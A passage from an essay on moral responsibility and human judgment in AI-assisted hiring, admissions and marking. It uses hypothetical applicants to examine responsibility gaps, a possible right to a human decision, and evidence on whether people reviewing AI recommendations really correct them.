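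Most of what went wrong for Daniel is therefore part of the older problem. Older remedies, such as recording who chose the tool, who set the pass mark and who approved the rejection, work on that part, but finding the unwritten rule requires testing.

### Is there a gap, and would it matter?

Many philosophers reply that somebody nearly always had enough control to be responsible. According to *Responsibility Gaps*, Himmelreich (2019) holds that a gap arises only when a merely minimal agent does something for which nobody is responsible, but for which a human would have been responsible had they done the same. This rules out floods and storms, which aren't agents. It may rule out Daniel's tool too, since a program that turns an application into a number hardly seems to act. Even if it does act, the head of personnel chose to use it and decided what it should predict and where to set the pass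 mark. That is a good deal of control, although it doesn't extend to each applicant's score.

Köhler, Roughley and Sauer (2018) treat responsibility gaps as a matter of degree. As *Responsibility Gaps* describes their account, a gap exists only if it seems fitting to hold people to account to a certain degree and the available candidates do not deserve that much. Nobody in Daniel's case did anything terrible, but a wrong rejection doesn't call for terrible guilt. Perhaps the vendor deserves a little blame for its patchy testing and the company rather more for never asking about it, and perhaps that is enough. The answer changes if the tool has turned away thousands of people like Daniel, because the total harm is then large even though the faults are still small.

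Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that there is a responsibility gap. In his view, blame is only one of several responsibility practices. When nobody is a fitting target for blame, people can still demand reasons and correct the system so that it does better in future. This helps Daniel only in part. Correcting the model would help the next applicant with fixed-term contracts, and demanding reasons would help Daniel if somebody could give them. *Responsibility Gaps* also rightly points out that if there are several forms of responsibility, the absence of a gap in one doesn't show that there is none in another.

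Königs (2022) grants that responsibility gaps may arise but thinks we need not be too concerned about them. He argues that when a system causes harm because someone was negligent, reckless or malicious, that person is to blame however autonomous the system is. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that this position contradicts itself. In his view a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity by definition bothers someone. He reasons that being able to assign responsibility is good because it discourages harm, so being unable to assign it must be bad.

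Champagne's argument from definition works only if "gap" already means a regrettable absence. If it means a mismatch between the blame people want to assign and the blame anyone deserves, the problem may be what people want. His robots are also very different from Daniel's tool. He says that nobody has yet built a robot that makes its own decisions, and that only strict autonomy, close to free will, produces the gap. He doesn't count a robot as truly autonomous if its manufacturer had some input into the particular act. So by his account, Daniel's vendor and employer can't use the tool's autonomy as an excuse.

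His point about discouraging harm is stronger. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also worry that people who can legitimately avoid blame have less reason to be careful. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* replies that harm can be prevented without punishment. If an algorithm ignores every cover letter from a woman, a programmer may be able to fix it and so prevent the next wrong, whether or not anyone can rightly be punished. But somebody has to want the fix. A lift company hears from angry executives when its lifts are slow, whereas an employer that turns away a good applicant hires someone else and may be content. The threat of blame is therefore probably more useful in hiring than in lift maintenance.

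Two other philosophers, Simpson and Müller, compare AI to bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse even when everybody has taken reasonable precautions, and people accept that nobody is to blame as long as the risk to each person is as low as is technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but they object that engineers have no settled standard of reasonable care for AI as they do for bridges, and that leaving technical experts to set the acceptable level of failure lets them make a moral decision. For example, raising Daniel's pass mark from 60 to 70 would give the company fewer weak recruits but turn away more people like him, and an engineer has no special authority on how to weigh one against the other.

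Danaher has since gone further, arguing that some gaps are welcome. *Responsibility Gaps* summarises his case, which concerns tragic choices, where even the right action does harm that seems to call for a response. People can take on the burden of such choices themselves, deny that the choices are tragic, or delegate them. He thinks that delegating to a machine is sometimes best, because it spares people anguish that a machine can't feel and gets them to do what they should. A manager who must dismiss one of three equally good employees might be glad of this. But her discomfort is also a reason to look for an alternative, such as shorter hours for all three. If there is none, a lottery would spare her the choice without any pretence that the three differ. Danaher's argument gives no reason to welcome a gap in Daniel's case, because his rejection was a plain mistake.

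### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Even when nobody deserves the blame, someone might volunteer to take it. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high military or political standing agrees in advance to accept responsibility for whatever autonomous weapons do, even if only the agreement connects that person to a particular act. In return, the person gets the prestige of the office. Champagne and Tonkens admit that holding someone responsible for an act they had no causal part in looks like scapegoating, but they think informed consent can make it fair. They don't endorse the weapons themselves.

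Kiener (2022) suggests that a person can take responsibility after the event by accepting the consequences that a fully responsible person would have faced. According to *Responsibility Gaps*, he sees a dilemma in blaming whoever holds the top job. A chief executive who was at fault is already blameworthy, so there was no gap to fill, and one who was not at fault doesn't become blameworthy because of a job title. Kiener draws on the philosopher David Enoch, who nevertheless thinks that nobody can choose to accept blame, and Enoch seems right. If the recruiter tells Daniel that she will take the blame, saying so doesn't put her at fault. But she can take on duties, such as apologising and reopening his application, and these are most of what Daniel needs.

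But it would be unfair to demand this of the recruiter. The bargain that Champagne and Tonkens describe is between an institution and someone powerful who gains from it. The recruiter did not choose the tool, cannot change its settings, and would risk her job if she refused to sign, so her consent would mean very little. The same is true of a teacher whose school has bought marking software and told her to use it. People who check a machine's output already tend to be blamed for failures they could hardly have prevented, and a signed undertaking would make that worse. If the recruiter chooses to call Daniel and apologise, that is decent of her, but it doesn't replace an apology from the company.

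The head of personnel or the head of a school is a much better candidate to take responsibility. They choose the system, benefit from it and can withdraw it. Even for them, an unlimited promise seems wrong, because it treats careful and careless users alike and so doesn't reward care. A limited promise would be more useful. For example, the head of personnel could promise to hear complaints about the tool, have a person reconsider the application and put mistakes right, whoever was at fault. *Responsibility Gaps* questions whether a new chief executive can genuinely apologise for conduct in which they played no part. A company can avoid this difficulty by apologising in its own name, since it is the same company whoever runs it.

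### When harms are small and nobody notices

The best-known cases in this debate involve a single dramatic event, such as an air strike or a crash. When decisions about learning and work go wrong, the harm is usually spread across many people and hard to notice. Suppose that Daniel's tool screens ten thousand applicants a year and wrongly rejects two in every hundred. Two hundred people a year lose a fair chance of a job, and none of them can tell from a standard email that they were wrongly rejected. The company can't tell either, because it never finds out how the people it turned away would have done.

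Liability law does not deal well with harms of this kind. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that it requires strict proof of causation and a certain seriousness, and suits one clear fault better than many small ones. Rich companies can also afford to pay damages. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci draw a comparison from work on pollution, where it would make little sense to hold individuals liable for their tiny shares, although other people may still blame them and governments can discourage the behaviour in other ways. Job applicants do sometimes sue, as in *Mobley v. Workday*, an American lawsuit over a vendor's screening software, but someone has to suspect a pattern first.

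Errors for which nobody deserves blame are probably rare in schools and workplaces. The tools do limited jobs, the kinds of mistake they make are fairly predictable, and the school or employer can usually decide not to use them. The most likely case is one where a school or employer tested a tool carefully, but the tool still made an error that no reasonable test would have found. It seems acceptable that nobody deserves blame for such an error, as long as the institution corrects the result.

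Gaps in answerability are much more likely, and they are worse in hiring than in marking. A student sees the mark and the criteria, and can usually appeal to someone who can reread the essay. An applicant often sees neither the score nor the rule behind it. Public bodies that buy in a system also risk a gap in public accountability. A parent who asks a state school why software put her child in the lower mathematics group may find that only the vendor knows the reason and won't disclose it.

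The gap in active responsibility is the most plausible, because errors that nobody looks for can continue for years. Narrowing it also takes fairly little time or money. A company could give a named person the time to read a random sample of rejected applications each month and the power to stop the tool, and a school could do the same with low marks. This would also affect blame, because that person could no longer say that checking was somebody else's job.

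## Should some judgments be made by a person even if an AI is as accurate?

Ruth applies for an engineering degree, and the university's admissions software turns her down. Her grades fell in her last year at school because she was working nights to help with her family's rent, and she mentioned this in one line of her application. Suppose the university has compared the software with its best admissions tutors for several years and found that it makes as many mistakes as they do, of the same kinds. Ruth then can't complain that a tutor would have been more likely to judge her correctly, but she may still feel that a person should have decided.

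Legal scholars discuss this as a possible right to a human decision. European data protection law contains a version of it, but the moral question is whether Ruth would have a good claim even if no law gave her one. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues that people generally have no such claim. He writes about state decisions, such as welfare and bail, but most of his points apply to a university too. He points out that people choose a system's purpose, design and training data, so every machine decision contains some human judgment. The right must therefore be to human judgment that comes after the software has assessed the particular person. Huq finds no reason why that timing should matter in every case.

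### How good are people at these decisions?

Software could plausibly match the tutors, since much simpler methods have done better than experts. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 17 studies containing 25 separate samples of workers and students. Each study compared predictions from a formula, which combined test scores, interview ratings and other information in the same way for everyone, with predictions from an expert or committee that weighed the information by judgment. With one partial exception, the formula never used information that the experts lacked, and the experts often had more.

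The researchers then correlated each method's predictions with what happened later. A correlation of 0 means the predictions were no guide to the outcome, and 1 means they matched it perfectly.

| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| College grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
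| Other academic outcomes, such as completing a degree | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for. For job performance, that is about 19% for the formula and 8% for the experts, so even the formula left about four fifths unexplained. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that when an employer hires 30% of applicants, relying on expert judgment instead of the formula loses about a quarter of the improvement that selection makes in the rate of acceptable hires.

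The experts' main weakness seems to have been inconsistency. A recruiter may give an interview great weight for one applicant and very little for the next. Earlier research found that such departures from habit add little or nothing to the accuracy of predictions. A formula built from an expert's own past judgments tends to predict better than the expert, because it applies the same weights every time.

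The evidence fairly consistently favours formulas over human judgment, but there isn't much of it. Some samples date from the 1940s, and several are tiny. In one group of 38 students, the faculty's ratings predicted better than the formula, with a correlation of 0.74 against 0.54. Formulas also tend to do a little worse on new people than on those used to set their weights, and when the researchers made the strictest allowance for this, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes. But the researchers could not correct for errors in measuring the outcomes, or for studies that followed only the people who got in, and they think this makes the gap look smaller than it is. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, reviewed studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average, but substantially better in only a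 third to a half of the studies.

These results are less relevant to AI than they may seem. The formulas often relied on information that people had gathered, for example by interviewing applicants, and Kuncel and colleagues think people are good at collecting information and worse at combining it. That would support having a tutor interview Ruth and a spreadsheet add up the scores. A formula also gives identical applications the same score, whereas a language model may give the same essay two different marks. A university that asks a language model for an overall impression of each applicant could therefore bring back the inconsistency that made the experts do worse. The studies also used supervisors' ratings to measure job performance, so if supervisors undervalue some of their staff, a good formula will predict those unfairly low ratings.

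*In hiring, algorithms beat instinct* (Kuncel, Klieger and Ones, 2014) recommends using an algorithm to narrow the field and leaving the final decision to people. This is reasonable if accuracy is all that matters. But it means that only applicants who already look good on paper get to meet a person, which leaves out Ruth, whose case needs some explaining.

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) criticise the argument that machines should make judgments because people make them badly. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. They are right that a better prediction of Ruth's grades doesn't settle how the university should treat her, but it remains to be shown that treating her well requires a human decision-maker.

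### Attention to the individual case

The most familiar complaint about software like this is that it treated Ruth as a type. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, examines the idea behind this complaint, which he calls individual justice. It holds that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparison to previous cases or generalisation from them. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this idea. His reasoning fits a model trained on past applicants, which can only assess Ruth by relating her to them. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, makes a related point about courts. She argues that predictive algorithms get their authority from facts about populations, while the law has traditionally relied on a careful evaluation of the individual.

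But people generalise too. A tutor who reads Ruth's line about night work and gives her grades less weight does so because she knows how night work affects students. Without what she had learned from other cases, she would not know how to interpret the line. Huq adds that people often rely on statistics and that software can take account of individual facts. A language model can read Ruth's line as easily as a tutor can.

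A better version of the complaint is that a tutor can decide that something nobody planned for should count, and can defend that decision to her colleagues. If the university's criteria don't mention paid work, she can propose adding it. This discretion is valuable mostly because it leads to better decisions about unusual people, so it matters less if the software handles them equally well. A drawback is that a tutor who makes an exception for Ruth treats her better than other applicants who worked nights but didn't think to mention it.

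Huq finds that individual evidence matters differently in one case, when an institution decides what somebody did. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop shows a blue screen nine tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen has a different kind of evidence, because she would have seen red if the screen had been red, while the owner would still have believed it was blue.

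Suppose a university punishes a student for cheating because nine tenths of students with her pattern of marks cheated. Like the laptop's owner, the university would have had the same evidence if she were innocent. Huq thinks this matters mainly because such punishments don't deter anybody, and deterrence is the state's concern rather than the individual's. That seems to underrate the student's own interest, since she can reasonably object to a punishment that her innocence would not have prevented. But her objection is to the kind of evidence used, so it applies to a lecturer who goes by her reputation and not to software that finds the passage she copied.

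### Someone who could stand in your place

*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) argues that in a democracy, the people who judge should be open to judgment themselves. On this view, a verdict is a form of self-rule because a juror can see that she might have been the defendant, and a machine can't judge in this way because it can't stand trial. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that this reason would hold even if machines became better in every measurable way. They also argue that reversible roles make room for mercy, which they think nobody could automate even in principle.

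Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that reversible roles serve further ends, which AI judges might achieve without them. For example, if the point is to keep judges from being careless with people whose lives are unlike their own, software might avoid that carelessness for other reasons. The reply works only if reversible roles are valuable for their results, which Brennan-Marquez and Henderson deny. Both views seem partly right, since some of a jury's appeal surely comes from the care jurors take and some from the defendant's equals making the decision.

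This argument applies to only some decisions about learning and work. Managers who appraise their staff are usually appraised themselves, and academics who review one another's papers are probably the closest equivalent to a jury in working life. The admissions tutor was once an applicant, but she will never again need a place on a first degree, so her decisions can't harm her in the way they harm Ruth. The owner of a small firm may never apply for a job. Most people who mark, admit or hire aren't subject to the kind of decision they make, so the argument can't explain why they in particular should decide.

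Mercy is a more promising reason to have a person decide in some cases. Huq objects that nobody is entitled to mercy, so it can't support a right to a human decision. That is true, but a school might still want to leave room for it. A head teacher who is deciding whether to expel a pupil can let him off because his mother has just died, even though he deserves the punishment. But a teacher who raises a mark from 58 to 60 out of pity misleads whoever reads the transcript and is unfair to a student who earned a 59.

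### Reasons a person can use

Ruth might care more about knowing why a decision was made than about who made it. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanation because they need it to look after their own interests within institutions that have power over them. Someone who knows an institution's rules and how it applied them can plan around them and object if the institution broke them.

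Even if the university was correct to reject Ruth, she needs to know why. If her mathematics was too weak, she could take another year to improve it. If the course was full of people with slightly higher grades, she might do better to apply elsewhere. Knowing that the software is right as often as a tutor doesn't help her choose.

Huq's main reply is that the state often acts without giving reasons. Judges overrule objections and the US Supreme Court declines most appeals without explanation. He also says that machine decisions do have reasons, which people supplied when they designed the system. Neither point helps Ruth much, because institutions that often fail to give reasons may still owe them, and she can't plan around reasons that exist only in a design team's records.

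But Ruth's need for reasons doesn't obviously call for a human decision. The easiest decision to understand would come from a published formula, with points for each grade and a cut-off, because she could check the sum herself. A tutor's overall impression would be harder to use and, if Kuncel and colleagues are right, would also predict less well.

It matters more that someone takes responsibility for the reasons. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have generative AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits, cutting the time for each from three hours to five minutes. The tool analyses the hearing transcript and the documents and recommends a result. A human referee who agrees signs the decision. One who disagrees must revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. Claimants would receive fluent reasons with a human signature,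 but five minutes leaves little time to read a transcript, and agreeing takes much less work than disagreeing. If a university wants to give reasons that a student can hold it to, someone has to consider them first.

### The chance to contest

Huq describes a case, taken from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, in which an Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Cases like hers are the best argument for letting people contest decisions. People usually know things about themselves that an institution doesn't, and an institution that can do them serious harm should hear them before its decision is final. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose an individual right to contest AI decisions, including university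 admissions, in addition to rules that check AI systems as a whole. They model this right on due process, the American legal principle that the state must follow fair procedures before it takes something important from a person.

Huq accepts that Taylor's case is troubling, but he thinks human review is a poor response to it. His objections are mostly practical:

- Reviewers make new mistakes as well as correcting old ones. Since 2005, when the US Supreme Court began to free judges from binding sentencing guidelines, the differences between judges have grown sharply and in some places almost doubled. Probation officers who overrode risk scores made the results less accurate.
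- The people who appeal aren't necessarily the ones with good cases. Wealth, education and social class probably predict who appeals, and a reviewer can't easily tell honest claims from dishonest ones.
- If the rule is fixed, as a speed limit is, new facts about the person make no difference.
- Money spent on individual reviews could pay for testing that fixes the system for everybody.

The evidence on sentencing and probation concerns officials who used their own discretion. Someone like Taylor brings a new fact, so that evidence doesn't show that hearing her would make decisions worse. The worry about who appeals is more serious. It seems very plausible in universities, where students whose parents have degrees are more likely to know that they can appeal and how to write the letter. A university could respond by reviewing every borderline rejection, and a random sample of the others, without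 waiting for anyone to appeal. Appeals are costly, but they are also a way of finding out what is wrong with a system, and Huq himself allows that individual reviews may help to diagnose wider problems.

People can have a right to contest a decision even if software makes it first, as long as a reviewer will consider the challenge and can change the result. A second AI system could correct mistakes, and that would be enough if nothing else mattered. But Ruth may also want the university to answer her, and that requires a person to take responsibility for the reply.

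### Respect and legitimacy

Susienka makes the clearest argument from respect. If she is right, the university wrongs Ruth a little even when its decision is correct, because nobody there thought about what the decision would mean to her.

Huq doubts that human decisions are more respectful, since a powerful stranger goes through the applicant's failings and may come to dislike her. He suggests that people may sometimes keep more of their dignity if no one looks at them, and mentions users of a therapy chatbot who find it easier to talk to than a person. This is a good objection to the claim that any human decision is better than any machine decision. A tutor with four hundred applications and two minutes for each doesn't appreciate what is at stake for Ruth either. But Susienka asks for a person who pays attention, and the objection doesn't show that such a person adds nothing. The case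 for a human decision seems strongest where the person being judged already has a relationship with the institution and the decision might end it. An employee of twenty years can reasonably expect her employer to have someone think about her before dismissing her, but an applicant to three hundred firms can't expect that from each one.

Giving some people a human decision-maker and others software also raises a question of equal treatment. Levesque (2024) uses the phrase "analog privilege" for arrangements in which most people get an automated approximation while a well-off or select few get a human being, with legal services and online content moderation as case studies. If a company has managers read every application for senior posts but lets software reject applicants for warehouse jobs, the warehouse applicants could fairly conclude that the company thinks they matter less, even if the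 software is equally accurate. The company could avoid this by using software for everyone or people for everyone.

The argument from legitimacy is about who has the right to decide. Suppose a stranger breaks into a university department and marks the students' essays perfectly. No student has to accept those marks, because they aren't the university's. Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), argues that power over people must be held by those with proper authority and used according to proper procedures, and that members of the community must be able to tell that it is.

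A university can authorise marking software, just as it authorises an external examiner, but buying the software isn't enough. If the teaching staff don't know what standards it applies, or the vendor changes them without notice, the staff have given up the authority that makes the marks legitimate. A vendor whose tool many employers use may hold more of this kind of power than any of those employers. In a footnote, Huq considers a related view, that the law's moral claim on citizens depends on their taking part as equals. He says he finds it unpersuasive but may not have a complete answer to it.

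Legitimacy matters most for public bodies and for schools, whose pupils can't easily leave. It matters less for a private firm, which can mostly hire whom it likes within the law. For all of them, the argument supports human control over the standards and the choice of system, but it doesn't require a person to decide each case.

### Is there a line between facts and judgments?

A popular proposal is to sort decisions by type. In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, Schneier (2025) suggests separating decisions based on facts from those based on judgment. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, so anybody would want the more accurate tool. A country's immigration policy depends on its values, so people should decide it. He expects AI working alone to outperform both people and human-AI teams on factual tasks, as it already does in chess.

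Marking and hiring both involve questions of fact and questions of value. Whether an essay cites a book that doesn't exist is a question of fact, while how much an original but flawed argument should earn compared with a safe and dull one is a question of value. The 58 combines the two. In Daniel's case, whether he would still be in the job after a year was a question of fact, though nobody could know the answer yet. Whether staying for a year mattered more than being good at the job was a question of value, and so was the pass mark of 60. Even the tumour case involves a value judgment, since someone has to decide how many false alarms are worth one extra cancer found. Chess is unusual because the rules settle who has won.

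The line is more useful for dividing up a single decision than for sorting whole decisions. People can settle the values, and software can do some of the rest. Schneier himself imagines a similar division, in which people work out the rules and machines apply them and send back the hard cases. But the software would have to recognise a hard case, and Ruth's application looked like an easy one because her grades were low.

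Another problem with drawing the line by what machines can do is that their abilities change. Huq, writing about predictive tools in 2020, said that machine learning was good at predictions where there is plenty of past data but unsuited to decisions with an ethical element, and he saw no reason to expect this to change in the foreseeable future. Language models now answer ethical questions readily, even if the wording of a question can change the answer. In a comment, one of Schneier's readers asked what should happen when someone claims that a system is better at some ethical or political matter. If people keep such decisions only because they make them better, they should hand over that matter too. Those who would refuse need another reason, such as legitimacy, by which a country's immigration policy belongs to its citizens even if a machine would choose a wiser one.

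### What people want, and whether it settles the matter

People often say they would prefer a human to decide. Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, notes that at least some research finds that people see human judges as fairer than AI judges. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, ran experiments on personnel decisions and found that people judged the same decision less fair when an algorithm made it than when a person did. They attribute this to people feeling that the algorithm reduced them to numbers and left out qualities and circumstances that mattered.

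Much of this finding about fairness seems to rest on beliefs about accuracy. People who think an algorithm has left out something important expect it to misjudge them. Some of them might change their minds if they were shown that it had taken everything into account, but others might not. To find out how many would not, a study would have to give people convincing evidence that the algorithm was as accurate as a person.

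Acting on a preference for human judgment can lead to worse decisions. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. According to Huq, the city did so under pressure from residents, and the human choices that replaced the tool were right far less often. The preference may also change. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may come to demand decisions by AI, and Huq thinks that what now seems dehumanising may seem merely sensible to the next generation.

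Preference alone doesn't settle the moral question. An applicant might prefer an interviewer of his own religion, but that gives an employer no reason to provide one. Shany (2023) finds that advocates of new human rights have relied on moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support, and he applies these criteria to the proposed right to a human decision. In his view, the criteria mostly describe how such rights have won acceptance. Popular support can therefore help explain why a right exists without showing that the right should exist.

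But preferences should count for something. A university has to keep working with the students it judges, and they may stop trusting their marks if they think nobody has read their work. Where applicants' preferences differ, an institution might let them choose between a person and software. Someone who expects a recruiter to be prejudiced against her accent may well prefer the software. For the choice to be real, those who ask for a person would have to face no longer a wait and no worse a chance.

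### Which arguments depend on accuracy?

Most of the arguments combine a reason that depends on accuracy with one that does not.

| Argument | What disappears if the AI is as accurate | What remains | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the individual | The fear that software will miss unusual facts | Somebody's authority to decide that a new kind of fact should count | People who can revise the criteria |
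| A judge who could stand in your place | The hope that such a judge takes more care | Judgment by equals, and room for mercy | A human decision, mainly in trials and serious discipline |
| Usable reasons | Reasons as a way to catch mistakes | Knowing what to do next | Clear criteria, and someone who stands by the reasons |
| The chance to contest | Correcting errors of fact | An institution that has to listen and answer | A person with power to change the result |
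| Respect | The belief that a person would understand the applicant better | Having someone consider what the decision means to her | An attentive human decision where a close relationship may end |
| Legitimacy | Very little | The right people controlling the standards | Control of the system by those with authority |

The arguments that still hold when an AI is as accurate as a person therefore seldom require a person to make the first decision. The exceptions are decisions such as expulsion and the dismissal of a long-serving employee, where mercy or an existing relationship matters. Ruth has a good claim to a reason she can use, a hearing from someone who can change the result, and criteria that the university's own staff control. If she had all of these, it is hard to see what she would lose by having software read her application first.

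## Does a person who checks an AI's output really make the decision?

Schools and employers often respond to worries about AI by promising that a person reviews every decision. Ruth's university, for example, might tell her that a tutor approved her rejection. That means little until she knows whether he would also have approved a recommendation to offer her a place. If he would have, the software made the decision.

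People can follow advice and still decide for themselves, as a manager does when she takes a lawyer's word about a contract. But someone who is really deciding will sometimes notice and reject bad advice, so researchers have deliberately given people wrong or biased recommendations to see how much of the error ends up in their decisions.

### Why a suggested answer is hard to set aside

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have already seen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1974 with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. People who saw it stop at 10 typically guessed that African countries made up 25% of United Nations members, and people who saw 65 typically guessed 45%. If an irrelevant number can shift people's estimates, an AI's proposed mark of 58 probably can too.

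Automation bias, by contrast, depends on the suggestion coming from a machine. It can lead a teacher to accept a wrong mark, or to overlook a copied paragraph because the software did not flag it. The second mistake is harder to guard against, because nothing on the screen prompts her to look.

The two tendencies need different remedies. Warning a teacher that the software is unreliable might reduce automation bias, but the 58 may still influence her judgment. If she chooses her own mark before she sees the software's, she avoids both problems but saves no time.

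### A wrong mark with two labels

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether teachers correct a mark less readily when they believe it came from an AI. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The proposed mark was always wrong, because some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and the others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved 2. The researchers also randomly varied whether teachers were told the 5 came from a colleague or from an algorithmic grading system. Each teacher then gave the exercise a mark.

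The table shows how far the teachers' marks were from the fair mark, on average. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away.

| Proposed mark | Label: a colleague | Label: an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 when the work deserved 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 when the work deserved 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair mark if they thought an AI had proposed it than if they thought a colleague had. The difference was 0.20 points, or 0.30 points after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the teachers' age, subject and county. The adjusted difference equals 22% of the gap between the fair mark and the marks given by teachers who thought a colleague had made the proposal. When the proposed mark was too generous, the label made no statistically detectable difference.

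The AI label had a fairly small effect compared with the error that remained under both labels. The list of correct answers practically gave the teachers the fair mark, yet the average teacher's mark was still at least about half as far from it as the proposed 5. Anchoring is a likely reason, but the experiment had no group that marked without a suggestion, and some teachers may simply have been reluctant to give a pupil 2 out of 10. In September 2025, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) registered a further trial with about 1,500 teachers in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*. One group was to mark without a suggestion, a second was to see an AI's mark, and a third was to see the same mark with a short rationale.

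It is unclear why teachers deferred to the AI's harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness makes a grader seem competent, and in their statistical analysis, how able teachers thought the AI was accounted for much of the effect. But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers also weren't enthusiastic about letting AI grade, with an average willingness of −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. The effect seemed larger among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but the differences between groups were too uncertain to rely on. Schools should at least not assume that their most technically confident staff will be the best checkers.

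Real marking differs from this experiment in ways that could push the result in either direction. Teachers usually have no list of correct answers, and they get tired, but they know their pupils. Several participants said that a mark should reflect a pupil's illness or difficult home life, which the software might have no information about.

### Following a biased recommendation

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied bias in hiring in *No Thoughts Just AI*. Their 528 participants were American adults recruited online. Most had little or no hiring experience, so the results may not carry over to professional recruiters. In each round, a participant read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. Earlier raters had judged these four about equally qualified. The fifth CV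 came from a different line of work, to catch participants who weren't paying attention.

The AI was simulated, so the researchers could control how biased its recommendations were. For high-status jobs, such as construction manager, the probability that a participant would choose mostly White candidates was as follows:

| Recommendation | Probability of choosing mostly White candidates |
|---|---|
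| None | 49% |
| One White and one non-White candidate | 49% |
| Usually White candidates | 75% |
| Only White candidates | 90% |
| Usually non-White candidates | 25% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% |

Participants showed no preference without biased recommendations, but mostly reproduced the AI's preference when they received them. Their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's when its bias was moderate, and were slightly less biased than the AI's when its bias was extreme. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor shifted toward them. These results come only from rounds in which participants had avoided the unqualified candidate, so they had paid at least some attention to the CVs.

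But no single choice in this experiment was a mistake. If two candidates are equally good, it is reasonable to let a recommendation break the tie. The unfairness comes from breaking every tie in the same direction, which a recruiter who sees a few candidates at a time can't easily notice. A careful and fair-minded checker could therefore pass the bias along. To find it, someone has to compare the outcomes of many decisions.

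Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test, which measures unconscious links between race and status, before they chose. Their choices seemed about 13% less in line with stereotypes. None of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant, so this is weak support for bias training.

### When does a person improve on the AI?

People sometimes trust a machine too little. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that radiologists did no better on average when they had an AI's predictions. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as if they were independent of their own reading of the scan.

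Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how well people did alone, AI did alone, and the two did together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

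People working with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people (g = −0.54), but better than both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46).

In one experiment in the review, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI, which was still worse than the AI alone at 73%. On identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but the two together were right 90% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, and that people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong moments.

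These studies mostly predate the current generation of chatbots, but later work has found much the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, draws on an almost entirely different body of research, on generative AI. It also found that people with AI did better than people alone but, on average, did not beat whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results.

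Human review helps most where people are better than the AI, which is also where an institution has the least reason to use the AI. As the software improves, accuracy becomes a weaker reason to have a person confirm each output. But software that is more accurate than teachers on average might still be consistently unfair to second-language writers, and human review could be worth having for that reason alone if it caught such errors.

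### What does checking achieve in 1,000 decisions?

A rough calculation with assumed numbers shows how the time a checker has affects the result. Suppose a university has 1,000 essays to mark. Its software proposes a seriously wrong mark for 100 of them (10%), and a teacher needs 15 minutes to mark an essay from scratch. The number of errors left after review is 100 times the share that the teacher misses.

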